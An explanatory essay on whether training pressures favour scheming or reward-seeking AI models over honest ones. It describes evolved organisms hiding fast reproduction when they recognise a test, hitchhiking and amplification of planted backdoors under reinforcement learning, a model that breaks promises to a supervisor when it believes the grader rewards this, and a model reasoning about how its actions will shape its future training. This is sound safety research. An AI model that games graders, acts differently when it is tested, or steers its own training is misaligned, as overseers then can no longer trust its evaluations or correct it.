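A schemer might contain most of an honest model. It represents what the developers want, reasons that doing what they want serves its own aim, and then does it. A network could skip the middle step by connecting "what the developers want" directly to its actions. That design would be shorter and faster, so simplicity pressure would favour it.

Grokking shows that training can replace one circuit with another even after a network gets the training answers right. But those networks were trained with much stronger weight decay than language models usually are. The new circuit also needed smaller weights than the old one, and nobody has measured whether honesty needs smaller weights than scheming.

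Even a successful bypass would not immediately remove the hidden aim. Once the direct connection produced the good behaviour, the aim would no longer affect behaviour on the training inputs, but it might still affect behaviour on other inputs. It would have changed from covert to dormant, and weight decay would then have to remove it gradually.

A deceptive model, which does its tasks as a means to a hidden aim, can also earn more reward than an honest one. Suppose the graders reward the wrong answer on 2% of tasks. An honest model that solves every task as intended scores 98%, while a deceptive model that works out what the graders reward scores 100%. Training would then favour the honest model only if it were simpler by enough to outweigh the two-percentage-point difference in reward.

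### Organisms that played dead

In 2018, Lehman and colleagues published a collection of surprises from digital evolution, including a case where concealment evolved without anything like a plan. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving faster reproduction. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent.

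Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they recognised those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test but still reproduced quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment. This helped, but some organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates in the main environment and removing any organism that would have outcompeted its ancestors.

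The code that recognised the test was hidden, but a tie-break in favour of shorter programs would not have removed it, because a fast organism without it would have been eliminated. Detection was also easy as long as the inputs never changed, and Ofria's first fix worked by removing that clue. Language models can also recognise tests, and according to OpenAI, their awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests.

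### Selection of whole answers

Reinforcement learning brings gradient training closer to this kind of selection. The model produces several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Because the grader scores each answer as a whole, features of those answers that didn't contribute to the score also become more likely. This form of hitchhiking can occur even though ordinary gradient training mostly prevents hitchhiking by computing a separate slope for each weight.

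Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that it follows Price's theorem, which Poli and McPhee used to control program size. If s measures how much of a trait an answer shows, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability, then

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose users include a hint with each question, and training makes the model's right answers 1.2 times as likely and its wrong answers 0.8 times as likely.

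| Answer | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint, right | 30% | 36% |
| Follows the hint, wrong | 10% | 8% |
| Ignores the hint, right | 20% | 24% |
| Ignores the hint, wrong | 30% + 10% = 40% | 32% |

The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 40% to 44%, although the grader checks only whether the answer is right.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters, using multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model later followed almost every wrong suggestion in tests. The sum of the covariances from each step closely predicted the change. The experiment is evidence about selection rather than simplicity, since it did not compare the complexity of following suggestions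 with that of doing arithmetic.

Selection of this kind can also strengthen a planted behaviour. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) describes two models that were given, through poisoned fine-tuning, a tendency to rely on an outside helper controlled by an attacker. They did so in at most 0.2% of cases. Because the helper gave correct answers, using it earned reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on others. But the credential-stealing backdoor that Zhan and colleagues planted was nearly dormant during reinforcement learning and earned no reward, and the training barely changed its success rate.

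### Reward-seeking in one training run

A model that does what its grader rewards usually behaves the same as one that does what its developers want, so the two are hard to tell apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished them by changing what the models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows which authority the model follows.

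They applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Most of the preferences were about trivial matters, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They made 36 fine-tuned versions of the model at each stage and ran them on 14 coding tests. On average, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the results changed much less, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

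In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
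|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also trained models to please a particular authority, and the method mostly identified the right one.

The evidence comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was uneven across tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. More reinforcement learning evidently doesn't produce it in every model.

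Højmark and colleagues' results show a covert tendency growing during a real training run, under whatever simplicity pressures that run contained. They did not measure the complexity of reward-seeking or vary any simplicity pressure, so their results don't show which design is simpler. The results also don't show that o3 was scheming, because the method can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses it to protect another aim.

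Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training and, in about 5% of sampled episodes, found signs that the model was aware of a grader even though neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. This bears on the speed argument because pressure to write less would not necessarily remove such unwritten reasoning.

### Varied training and general strategies

Developers often respond to unintended behaviour by training on a wider range of tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common in reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical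 toy model, in which reward-seeking becomes dominant if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training consists of 2,000 updates divided equally among several environments, and each update makes any strategy that works in its environment 1% more influential. A habit that works in only one environment gains influence only during that environment's share of the updates, while a general strategy gains influence during all of them. Suppose also that the general strategy starts with a millionth of the influence of each habit.

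| Number of environments | Influence of the general strategy compared with each habit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 60 |

The calculation assumes that what the model learns about the general strategy in one environment carries over fully to the others. If less carried over, the general strategy would need more variety to win.

Of the three lines of 2026 research on reward-seeking and reasoning about training, this one has the clearest connection to simplicity. One rule that works in a hundred environments usually has a shorter description than a hundred separate habits, so simplicity pressure would also favour general strategies. But "do what the developers intend" and "satisfy the grader" are both general strategies. Neither varied environments nor simplicity pressure determines which one replaces the narrow habits, although the reward favours satisfying the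 grader wherever the two differ.

### A model that considers its own training

A schemer would also benefit from predicting how training will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports such reasoning in transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. The tests did not mention training or future models, but the model occasionally reasoned that its answers might become training data, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It took this into account when deciding what to do.

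In the examples Højmark and Newman describe, the model seemed to be protecting aims it thought its developers wanted. The same reasoning could protect an aim the developers would reject. Højmark and Newman think this reasoning most likely developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

This finding is relevant to concealment and gradient hacking, but not directly to simplicity. The transcripts show a model taking its future training into account, which a schemer would need to do, but they don't show that its choices changed the outcome of any training run. They also don't show how many weights the reasoning uses, or whether a penalty on those weights would remove it.
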